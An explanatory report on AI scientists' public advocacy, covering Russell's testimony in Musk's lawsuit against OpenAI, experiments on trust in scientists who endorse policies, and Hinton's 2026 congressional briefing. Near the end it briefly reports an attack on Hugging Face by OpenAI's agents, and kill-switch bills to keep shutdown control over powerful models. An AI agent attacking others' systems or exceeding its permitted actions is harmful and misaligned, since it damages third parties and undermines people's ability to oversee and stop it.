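The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Russell, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, testified for Musk as his only expert witness on AI technology. Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour* mentions up to 40 hours of preparation, which would come to $200,000.

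#### What the judge excluded

Russell had written a report on AI safety before the trial, and OpenAI asked the judge to exclude his testimony as unreliable. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she rejected much of this request but ruled that he could not give an opinion on how likely catastrophe or extinction was. The jury would therefore not hear estimates like Hinton's recent one, which put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

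Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, then prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe but gave no number. He argued that the judge had banned only numbers. On 30 April, she replied that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, because the trial was about breach of charitable trust. Molo insisted that the risk was real. "I believe that you believe that," she answered, and pointed out that his client was developing the same technology.

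The judge based her ruling that day on relevance, so it doesn't mean she found Russell's fears unscientific. AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company's evolution* (2026) quotes her as saying that a federal court might one day hold a trial on the safety of AI. She also said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

#### What he told the jury

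Russell testified on 4 May. He listed dangers he was still allowed to mention, including mass unemployment, disinformation, discrimination, cyberattacks, and some users becoming so attached to chatbots that they develop psychosis. He called AI safety "an unsolved scientific problem".

His main argument was that the race to build AGI might make safety a secondary consideration. Whichever company built AGI first would gain a large and growing lead, he said, and a few companies might end up controlling most of the world's economic activity. Each company therefore felt it had to stay in the race.

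The argument is plausible, and Russell is well qualified to speak about the technology, though how companies respond to a race is partly a question for economists. The argument also had little to do with OpenAI itself. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) noted that it was not Russell's job to study OpenAI's corporate documents or judge its safety policies. Musk had to prove that specific people had broken a specific commitment, and Russell could only explain why a company in OpenAI's position might be tempted to break one.

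During cross-examination, a lawyer told Russell that Tesla, another of Musk's companies, was trying to build AGI, and asked whether the same financial incentives would apply to Musk. Russell said he did not know whether Tesla was doing this, but "if that hypothesis is correct, then, yes", Local News Matters reported.

Russell's honest answer hurt the side that was paying him. If racing makes every company careless, weakening OpenAI would mostly help the next company in the race. His argument counts against the restructuring only if a nonprofit in charge would be better than ordinary directors at resisting the pressure to race. Encode had argued this in its brief, and Russell had said it in December 2024, but his testimony to the jury was about the race.

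Musk's own testimony did not help his expert. He testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought to make a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But under questioning he agreed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit, and described them as socially beneficial.

On the legal question, the jury heard from two law professors, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard. Both found nothing wrong with the for-profit business that OpenAI had set up with Microsoft, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

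### A signature, a brief and a paid witness

By May 2026 the scientists and their allies had opposed OpenAI's plans in several ways, and outsiders can check more about some of these than others.

| | Unpaid signature | Amicus brief | Paid testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Hinton on *Not for Private Gain* | Encode in December 2024 | Russell in May 2026 |
| Evidence of the speaker's interest | Whatever the signer or a reporter discloses | A statement about who wrote the brief and paid for it | The fee, and who pays it |
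| How opponents can test it | They can publish a reply, which the signer may ignore | They can answer in writing | They can try to exclude it, then question the witness under oath |
| Main weakness | Nobody has to explain what the signer knows | The judge may give it no weight | One side chooses the witness, and the judge limits the subject |

An unpaid signature seems the most disinterested of the three, since Hinton had nothing obvious to gain from it. But it is also the hardest to test, because nobody could make him explain which parts of a long legal argument he had checked. The statements he and Russell gave to Encode's press release were no easier to test, because they were not part of the court papers and the brief's funding disclosure did not cover them.

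Russell's fee is a good reason for suspicion. American lawyers may not pay an expert more for a win, but an expert who wants to keep the work or be hired again has a reason to please the client. Russell, however, had said much the same things without pay in 2023 and 2024, so the money doesn't explain his opinions. It might explain why he was willing to express them on behalf of Musk, whose own company was in the race he was warning about.

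As a paid witness, Russell also had to answer the most awkward question a hostile lawyer could ask, which was whether his objections to OpenAI apply equally to xAI. Hinton, as a signatory, has never had to answer it under oath.

### The verdict

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft.

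A *statute of limitations* sets a deadline for suing. Musk had three years to bring his main claim. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so he couldn't sue over harm he suffered before August 2021. The cut-off for his claim against Microsoft, which he added in November 2024, was November 2021. Microsoft's lawyer showed the jury a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk said Altman had later reassured him, but the jury evidently did not think this excused the delay.

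Both sides overstated what the verdict meant. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the jury had not found that either. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) correctly called the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose". They added that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

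The verdict is also irrelevant to Hinton and Russell's objection because Musk's complaint covered OpenAI's deals with investors from 2019 onwards, while the scientists objected to the December 2024 plan for the nonprofit to give up control. In its brief, Encode even praised the capped-profit structure of 2019 as a way of protecting the mission. What Musk knew in 2021 has no bearing on whether a plan announced three years later was a good idea, and OpenAI had replaced that plan with a milder one before the trial.

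A victory for Musk would not have proved the scientists right either. Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge and jury had to decide whether Altman's and Brockman's early messages to Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether the two men later violated it. They could have answered yes to both without deciding whether AI is dangerous or whether a nonprofit makes it safer.

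Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that he would succeed, because when he should have known about the harm is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury on such questions. In July she appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. Musk's antitrust claims and the counterclaims against him were still undecided, and a party usually has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing. xAI had filed an appeal by that month, but in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets. If Musk does appeal, Murray and Andhov expect the court to consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person in his position should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

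## Does endorsing a specific policy make the public trust scientists less?

Endorsing a specific policy usually does not reduce trust in scientists by much, judging by experiments in which Americans read statements from fictional scientists. Most of the endorsements did not measurably lower the scientists' credibility, and a few raised it. The clear losses came when a scientist called for compulsory flu shots, and when scientists or a scientific journal took sides in party politics.

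None of these experiments dealt with AI. Their results apply to Hinton, Bengio and Russell only as far as AI bills resemble the policies tested and famous scientists resemble invented ones.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, has described several roles that scientists can take in a policy debate. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) summarises three of them. A *pure scientist* reports facts, an *honest broker* sets out a range of possible policies, and an *issue advocate* argues for a particular one. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, prefers a continuum, on which a statement is closer to advocacy the more it depends on the speaker's own values.

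One person can take several of these roles. Bengio was an issue advocate when he signed the letter for SB 1047, but he was closer to an honest broker when he led the International AI Safety Report, which gave the drawbacks of both acting early and waiting. Li's expert group in California also came close to that role, since it recommended measures without endorsing or opposing any bill. The 2023 extinction statement fits none of the three roles well, because its signers went beyond the facts by naming a global priority but didn't propose a policy.

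An honest broker on SB 1047 might have explained what California could expect from compulsory tests, liability alone, licences, or waiting for Congress. That would have helped Senator Wiener while he was drafting the bill, but it would have been less useful in late August 2024, when legislators could only vote yes or no.

Scientists disagree about advocacy. For *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain in 2018. Those who opposed advocacy had two main worries. One was that political aims might distort a scientist's research, or make others suspect that they had. The other was that scientists who campaign on matters outside their field misuse authority that people gave them for something else. One interviewee said that an advocate can still do valid science but has "lost something in terms of the objectivity".

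Others saw advocacy as a duty. They argued that scientists have to correct politicians or companies that misrepresent the evidence, and that people who see a danger first should warn everyone else. Many interviewees were sympathetic to both views.

Much of this dispute is about ethics, which no experiment can settle. But opponents also often rely on the factual claim that the public trusts scientists less when they advocate. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told the Earth science magazine Eos in 2016 that he had "never actually seen any good evidence of that".

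### A warning with and without a policy

Lewandowsky was commenting on an experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published in 2017. More than 1,200 people read statements by Dr David Wilson, a fictional meteorologist, with six levels of advocacy. Some statements only reported a recent finding, for example that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. Others called for a specific policy, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants. The participants rated the credibility of both Dr Wilson and scientists in general.

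According to Eos, the ratings hardly changed, except that Dr Wilson's credibility fell slightly after he called for more nuclear power plants. Kotcher's team concluded that which policy a scientist supports may matter more than whether he supports one. They had expected a larger effect. While working at the National Academy of Sciences, Kotcher had seen how strongly scientists disapproved of advocacy.

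The statements in the study were milder than what the AI scientists did. They appeared as Facebook posts, and the researchers did not test newspaper articles, interviews or rallies.

Beall and colleagues, from the same university, used newspaper articles on four topics. In late 2015 they randomly divided 2,453 American adults into twelve groups. Each group read part of a USA Today article by Dr Wilson, this time described as "a recognized international expert". One group read only that flu was more dangerous than people had thought. Two other groups read this too, along with his call for a new law. For one group the law would put up signs about hand washing, and for the other it would require every American to have a yearly flu shot. The other nine groups read similar articles about marijuana, severe weather and climate change. The design closely matches the comparison between a general warning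 and a specific endorsement.

Participants then rated Dr Wilson from 1 to 8 on nine traits, including expertise, honesty and concern for society. His average was 5.77. The table shows how much his rating differed from the one he received when the article contained only the warning. "Significant" means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Topic | Milder law | Change | Stricter law | Change |
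|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Yearly flu shots for everyone | −0.38 (significant) |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medicinal use | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28 (significant) | Limits on coastal development | +0.26 (significant) |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.29 (significant) | A compulsory measure | +0.01 |

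Only one of the eight endorsements did measurable harm, and three helped. Beall and colleagues suggest that people may want experts to tell them both that a danger exists and what to do about it.

The zeros in the table do not rule out small changes. Each group had only about 200 people, and a change of 0.26 counted as significant while 0.22 did not, so a real loss of a tenth of a point would have gone unnoticed. The three gains are also less certain than the loss. With eight independent comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the probability that at least one will look significant is about one in three even if there are no real effects. The flu result is much less likely to be due to chance, because it passed a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

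Participants also rated Dr Wilson's possible motives for writing the article. Those who read his call for compulsory flu shots rated his desire to serve the public 0.37 points lower on a seven-point scale, and his political motivation 0.54 points higher. On every topic, each additional point for public service was associated with a credibility rating 0.26 to 0.41 points higher. Each additional point for personal gain was associated with a rating about 0.1 points lower. Once Beall and colleagues accounted for the other motives, the belief that he was politically motivated made no difference to his credibility. The belief that he was trying to persuade readers did not lower it either.

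These links between motives and credibility are only correlations. People who already liked Dr Wilson may have assumed that he meant well.

#### The warning itself can cost something

*Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018) compared the four warnings with one another. None of the 808 participants read about a proposed law, yet Dr Wilson's credibility was lower when he warned about marijuana (by 0.56 points) or climate change (by 0.33 points) than when he warned about flu.

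The marijuana comparison is the better one because he was a public health expert in both cases. He warned about both climate change and severe weather as a meteorologist, and his rating was an insignificant 0.08 lower for the climate warning. Readers also thought him more conservative when he warned about marijuana and more liberal when he warned about climate change.

A scientist who says nothing about policy may still not look neutral. Dr Wilson lost more credibility by choosing to warn about marijuana than by calling for compulsory flu shots, and a scientist who signed only the 2023 extinction statement could have lost credibility with people who thought the danger absurd.

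The two studies are not independent evidence. The dates, articles and group sizes suggest that the 808 people were the "warning only" groups in the survey of 2,453. Kotcher, Beall and Vraga also worked together, so three of the most relevant papers come from one team and use the same fictional scientist.

### Does it help to state one's values?

A scientist who endorses a law could try to keep people's trust by being open about the values behind the endorsement. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Values in environmental research*, using the example of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that some studies have linked to health problems.

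In the first experiment, 494 online workers in the United States read the last slide of a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence. He concluded either that the chemical BPA harmed people or that it didn't. On some slides he also prioritized public health or economic growth, and on others he mentioned no values. The next day, 482 other people read a slide in which he recommended stronger or weaker regulation. Both groups used seven-point scales to rate his character, his competence, and how much they trusted him to be fair and independent.

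Stating his values did not improve Dr Spence's ratings in any subgroup, even among people who shared those values. When he put economic growth first, his ratings fell by 0.55 to 1.05 points across the two experiments. When he put public health first, they fell by 0.31 and 0.46 points in the first experiment. In the second, where he recommended a policy, the overall change was not significant.

His conclusions made a bigger difference. Dr Spence scored 1.24 points higher on character and competence, and 1.46 higher on trust, when he called for stronger regulation than when he called for weaker regulation. These differences are several times larger than any that Beall and colleagues found.

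This seems more encouraging for scientists who support AI laws than for Ng and LeCun, who opposed one, but Elliott and colleagues did not test a version in which Dr Spence made no recommendation. Readers may have trusted him less for wanting less regulation without trusting him more for wanting more. The participants were also younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. And few people are enthusiastic about BPA, whereas many use AI and might miss it.

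People who cared more about economic growth than public health rated Dr Spence 0.89 points lower on character and competence when he put public health first and called for stronger regulation. This group would include a politician worried about jobs and many of the people the SB 1047 campaign had to win over. But this part of the analysis had only 67 participants, and their trust in his fairness did not fall significantly.

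### Taking sides between parties

Larger losses of trust appear when a scientific body endorses a candidate. In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 American adults in summer 2021. Half of them read a summary of the endorsement with a picture of the article. The others read about Nature's new visual design. The analysis left out people who supported neither Biden nor Trump.

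The results below are in *standard deviations*, which measure how widely people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, a change of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

- *Trust in Nature.* Trump supporters' confidence that Nature was well informed fell by 0.85, and their confidence that it was unbiased fell by 0.63.
- *Requests for information.* Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. In the control group, 37 per cent of Trump supporters asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement.
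- *Trust in American scientists.* Trump supporters' confidence in scientists in general fell by 0.13 on knowledge and 0.16 on impartiality.
- *Biden supporters.* Their confidence that Nature was well informed rose by 0.11. Their other changes in trust were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Nature's endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. Nature lost a lot of trust among Trump supporters and gained a little among Biden supporters. Although the sample had about three Biden supporters for every two Trump supporters, average confidence in Nature's knowledge fell by about 0.27 standard deviations.

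The loss from endorsing compulsory flu shots in Beall's experiment also comes to about 0.27 standard deviations. But that was the average effect on everyone, whereas Nature's average understates the large loss among Trump supporters.

Scientists can also lose public trust by expressing ordinary political opinions. In *Politicized Scientists*, a 2024 University of Warwick working paper, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg examined the Twitter posts of about 98,000 American academics. Between 2016 and 2022, 44 per cent took a side at least once on abortion, climate policy, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 per cent of ordinary users.

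The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included real political posts. The participants found politically neutral academics the most credible. They rated strong Republicans 39 per cent less credible than neutral academics and strong Democrats 11 per cent less. They rated moderate Republicans 9 per cent less credible and moderate Democrats 7 per cent less. They were also less willing to read what the political academics wrote, by 42 per cent for strong Republicans and about 11 per cent for strong Democrats. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results.

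Party loyalty explains much of the pattern. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic academics about equally and rated Republican ones lower. Republicans preferred moderate Republicans but lost some confidence in the most conservative academics.

Alabrese and colleagues also ran a test with economists only that separated a political signal from the subject of the research. Republican participants found economists less credible merely for sharing research with a left-leaning message, as Vraga's readers had with warnings about marijuana. Credibility fell further when the economists also gave a left-leaning political signal.

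### What made some endorsements costly?

Partisanship is the best-supported explanation for the loss of trust. The largest losses came from endorsing a presidential candidate and from strongly partisan posts, whereas calls for a particular law mostly had little effect. Zhang points out that this fits Donner's continuum, because telling people how to vote is a stronger form of advocacy than telling them which policy would work.

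The AI letters were mostly nonpartisan. Wiener is a Democrat, but so are Newsom, Pelosi and Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047. The California Senate passed SB 53 with no votes against, and a Republican senator introduced the federal whistleblower bill. Few readers could have inferred from Hinton's signature which party he preferred.

The brief that Hinton supported in Musk's lawsuit was riskier. By December 2024 Musk was a prominent ally of Donald Trump, and a reader who saw only a headline might have taken Hinton's support as loyalty to Musk. None of the experiments tested a case like this, but the party results suggest that such an association could reduce trust more than a letter about a bill would.

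It is less clear that endorsing a policy damages a scientist's credibility because the policy is controversial. Participants in Beall's experiment rated the compulsory climate measure almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots (3.51 versus 3.64 on a five-point scale), but Dr Wilson lost credibility only when he endorsed the flu shots. Endorsing limits on coastal development, which were also controversial, raised his credibility rating.

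Beall and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because everyone would have to have the flu shot, while few people own land by the sea. If so, an AI bill like SB 1047 should be among the safer ones to endorse, because it put duties on a handful of companies and none on the average voter. A law that made chatbots slower or more expensive might be riskier to endorse, and opponents of SB 1047 told the public that it would eliminate jobs. Supporters of the bill therefore had good reason to repeat how few companies it covered.

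Many scientists believe that the public dislikes experts who speak outside their field. The 128 scientists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues thought it more acceptable to give opinions on their own subject than on others, and expected a small gain in reputation from speaking on their own. None of the experiments tested this belief by comparing the same recommendation from an expert and from someone in another field. Dr Wilson lost credibility over flu shots when he was a public health expert, although the policy was well inside his subject. As a meteorologist, he lost none by recommending limits on coal plants, which is partly a question of engineering and economics.

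The public may not notice when scientists speak outside their field. That would protect the scientists' reputations, but if an experiment finds no loss of trust, we can't infer that the trust was deserved.

Perceived motives may explain changes in trust better than the subject of the endorsement does. Dr Wilson's ratings rose and fell with the belief that he wanted to serve the public, and endorsing a party makes that belief harder to hold. The AI scientists may have been most vulnerable to doubts about their motives. Russell's fee for testifying against OpenAI gives people a reason to suspect personal gain. If it raised that suspicion by three steps on Beall's seven-point scale, the correlations suggest a loss of 0.24 to 0.36 points, about as much as Dr Wilson lost over the flu shots. The loss would be greater if the fee also weakened people's belief that Russell wanted to serve the public.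 Hinton is retired and was not paid for his signatures, so he is less vulnerable to these doubts.

### What does the public think of AI scientists?

AI scientists start with less public trust than most other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used surveys of representative samples of 1,500 to 1,750 American adults, who rated scientists from 1 to 5 on thirteen statements. The table gives some of the average ratings, where higher is more favourable. The figures for climate scientists are from November 2023 and the others from February 2025.

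| | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all statements | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans rate AI scientists 0.59 points lower than scientists in general on trustworthiness, but only 0.26 points lower on competence. An endorsement mostly puts perceived trustworthiness at risk, because few people would doubt Bengio's understanding of neural networks after he signed a letter about a bill. But Beall and colleagues averaged competence, honesty and concern into one score, which could have masked a fall in one of them.

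AI scientists score worst on unintended consequences, which is also the complaint that Hinton, Bengio and Russell make about their own field. Someone who fears what AI companies are doing might trust the three more for warning about it, or less because two of them helped invent the technology. Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists as a group, so the scores don't show which reaction is more common.

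The last row matters most for the question of party. In 2025 political ideology accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in how people rated AI scientists, compared with 17 per cent for scientists in general and 31 per cent for climate scientists. The gap between liberals and conservatives over AI scientists had also narrowed, from 0.48 points a year earlier. An endorsement usually does most harm when people think it comes from the other political side, and in early 2025 people hardly associated AI scientists with either side.

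Views of AI's risks were just as similar across parties. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Their report, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 48.7 per cent of Democrats, 47.0 per cent of Republicans and 49.5 per cent of independents thought AI very or extremely risky for society.

Among people who gave science little authority in public life, 52.9 per cent thought AI very or extremely risky, compared with 48.4 per cent of those who gave science the most. Many sceptics of science therefore already believe what Hinton warns about, so his warning should reduce trust in scientists less than a warning about climate change would. The figures also suggest that much of the public's fear of AI doesn't come from trusting scientists, so a famous scientist's signature may add little to it.

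People who agree about the danger may still disagree about scientists or remedies. Eom and colleagues note that Democrats and Republicans still differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The parties also differed somewhat on federal funding for AI research, which 54 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans supported. On average, respondents said that public debate about AI policy should be 57 per cent about science and 42 per cent about the public's values.

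These surveys may already be out of date, because Trump warned the states about regulating AI two months after the Wisconsin survey. If supporting AI rules comes to look like opposing Trump, signing a letter, which did little harm to trust in scientists in 2024, could reduce it as much as Nature's endorsement did.

#### Averages and audiences

Average trust can stay the same even when people react in opposite ways. In *There is not one public*, Bhatti and Wald (2026) used 927 Americans' ratings of scientists who worked on extreme heat or on Salmonella, a cause of food poisoning, to identify five groups: Enthusiasts, Optimists, Moderates, Skeptics and the Estranged. The Enthusiasts thought very highly of scientists and supported policies based on science. The Skeptics and the Estranged had little trust in scientists or scientific institutions, and the Estranged were the most cut off.

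All five groups rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill. So even people who distrust scientists tend to doubt their intentions more than their knowledge, as Walter's respondents did with AI scientists. If this also holds for AI, adding another Nobel laureate to a letter adds evidence of expertise, which most readers already grant. The Skeptics want to know whether the signers have the public's interests at heart, which prizes don't show.

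An endorsement could leave average trust in a scientist unchanged while lowering it among the people who most needed persuading. Suppose, with invented figures, that it raises the scientist's rating by 0.2 points among the 60 per cent of people who already trust scientists and lowers it by 0.3 among the other 40 per cent. The average stays the same, but the people who gained trust would have listened to the scientist anyway. Beall and colleagues found little sign that their results depended on the reader's politics, but they did not sort people by their initial trust in scientists.

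### Famous names, repeated letters and other audiences

#### Are famous scientists different?

Readers judged Dr Wilson on a few lines because they knew nothing else about him. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, decades of work and a well-known departure from Google. People who know this should change their minds about him less after one letter, because it is a small part of what they know.

But many Americans may know little more about Hinton than about Dr Wilson. Vraga and colleagues cite surveys in which people could not name a living scientist. A casual reader sees Hinton called "the godfather of AI" in a headline, which isn't very different from "a recognized international expert". In the experiments by Alabrese and colleagues, seniority and a highly ranked university raised an academic's credibility, so Hinton probably starts with more of it.

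Well-known scientists also attract opponents. In the experiments, nobody challenged Dr Wilson by claiming that he had misread the bill or that the groups behind it shared a funder. Beall and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a competing message makes their experiment less realistic. In 2024, Fortune published both Bengio's article supporting the California bill and Li's article opposing it. Seeing experts disagree might lower readers' trust in both, or make each look like a paid advocate for one side. It might also help readers notice which questions are still open.

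#### Do the effects add up?

Participants in these experiments read one message and answered the questions within minutes, but Hinton signed several letters and statements in two years. If each endorsement lowered Dr Wilson's rating as much as the call for flu shots did, and the losses added up, five would lower it by 1.9 points, from about 5.8 to 3.9. If only the first one surprised people, his rating would fall by about 0.4 points in total.

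Zhang's results support the smaller figure. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that Nature would endorse a candidate lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed one. This suggests that people's trust changes when they learn something new about a source. Someone who already regards Hinton as a campaigner for AI laws learns little from his next signature. But he may already have lost any trust he gained from that person by seeming neutral, which would make his general warnings less persuasive too.

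Trust could also recover over time, as people forget a letter they read about once. Zhang measured trust only right after people read about the endorsement, and warned that the effect might not last.

#### Can one scientist harm the others?

Hinton's choices could affect trust in AI researchers who never signed anything. Zhang found a small loss of trust in American scientists generally after Nature's endorsement, but suggested that this might only happen with a famous journal that people see as representing science. In Kotcher's experiment, which used an unknown meteorologist, the reputation of scientists as a whole hardly changed. Three well-known people fall somewhere between that meteorologist and Nature in prominence. Any spillover would probably fall on AI scientists, whose trustworthiness the public already rates below the middle of the scale.

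#### Other readers

The letters went directly to legislators, regulators and judges, who differ from a sample of the public. A legislator has staff who can check a claim, hears from lobbyists every day and expects people who write to her to want something. She may think no worse of a professor for endorsing a bill, since everyone else who wrote to her also took a side.

Alabrese and colleagues also asked 135 journalists from several countries, the closest thing to a professional audience in these studies, to rate the same kinds of profile. They found Republican academics 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones. Many of the journalists were liberal, which probably explains why their penalty for Democratic academics was only 5 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. If legislators' political preferences also affect their professional judgement, a letter from Hinton would persuade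 those who already liked the bill and have little effect on the rest.

In 2016 Lewandowsky also asked whether a credible scientist's statement changes anyone's mind. A scientist can keep his reputation and still have no influence, and Nature lost trust without changing opinion of either candidate. Most of these experiments measured only what people thought of the speaker, not whether they became more willing to support a carbon limit or a flu shot because Dr Wilson had asked for it.

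Several of Messling's interviewees feared losing their colleagues' respect more than the public's, because colleagues review their papers and judge whether their work is sound. Hinton and Bengio have little to lose in this way because they already have Turing Awards. A doctoral student who signed the academics' letter for SB 1047 has more at stake, particularly if a future employer opposed the bill. None of the experiments measured how scientists rated Dr Wilson.

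## How did lawmakers, opponents and events treat the signers afterwards?

After the SB 1047 veto, lawmakers continued to cite Bengio and listen to Hinton, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a paper with both men. Opponents spent millions of dollars to defeat a politician who had sponsored a bill that Bengio and Hinton endorsed. Part of what the four professors forecast in August 2024 came true, though no catastrophe had happened by early October 2026.

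### What committee staff took from Bengio

In July 2025, ten months after the veto, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) relied heavily on the International AI Safety Report in their analysis of SB 53. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries had written the report under Bengio's leadership. The staff opened with its warning about acting too early or too late and used its classification of the dangers: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks such as job losses and a few companies dominating the market.

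The staff also borrowed the phrase "evidence dilemma", meaning the problem of when to act, from the report, which was led by one of the professors Newsom had disappointed. They wrote that his veto message had stressed the importance of addressing this dilemma, although the passage they quoted from him doesn't include the phrase.

Bengio was already leading the report when he endorsed SB 1047, so his endorsement can't have earned him the job. The analysis does suggest that his summary of the evidence was still usable for the next bill, even though he had taken sides on SB 1047. But the same committee's staff had recommended SB 1047, so a committee that had opposed it would have been a better test.

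### Hinton's briefing in the Capitol

On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke to members of Congress at a private briefing hosted by Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) described it beforehand as bipartisan. The other speakers it listed were Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Sanders invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).

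Fourlis (2026) pointed out in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that this was not a hearing. Nobody testified under oath and there is no transcript, so the public knows only what people told reporters afterwards. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), Hinton said Congress had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, and called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". He said AI was already designing better AI and added, "We need to slow down."

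Those who attended took him seriously. Elizabeth Warren said she thought only minutes remained to get meaningful control of AI agents. She needed little persuading, having already written to Altman in 2024 about the employees' complaints. Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species deserved serious attention, and that Congress wasn't ready to seek a global solution. He also asked the Senate to pass a "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected.

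Hinton's standing was therefore not the main obstacle. The renewed interest owed more to the Hugging Face attack than to his standing. SBS reported that the attack had led both parties' leaders to reopen talks on older proposals. Ted Lieu, a Californian Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texan Republican, responded to it by introducing another kill-switch bill. Much like SB 1047, the bill would require developers of powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down. It would also let the government order a shutdown when necessary. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, hoped to move a bill on catastrophic risks but still didn't know whether the parties could agree.

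On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill goes far beyond what the four professors requested in 2024 and is closer to a petition Hinton signed in October 2025, which called for a ban on the "reckless development of superintelligence".

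At a 2026 panel, Sanders cited the 2023 extinction statement and complained that, despite years of warnings, senators had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. The four panellists agreed that prominent warnings, such as Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction, weren't overstated. But Sanders had chosen the panel, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other scientists think.

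### A paper with OpenAI's chief scientist

Twelve days after the briefing, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), which urged governments to prepare for AI that rapidly improves itself. Its 22 authors included Hinton; Bengio; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta. They spoke for themselves, not their employers, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026).

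They argue that AI could greatly expand the research workforce. Only thousands of people do research on frontier models today, but AI systems are taking over a growing share of the work. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems did 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Once AI matches an expert researcher, one developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. Those systems would help build better ones, which would do the next round of research.

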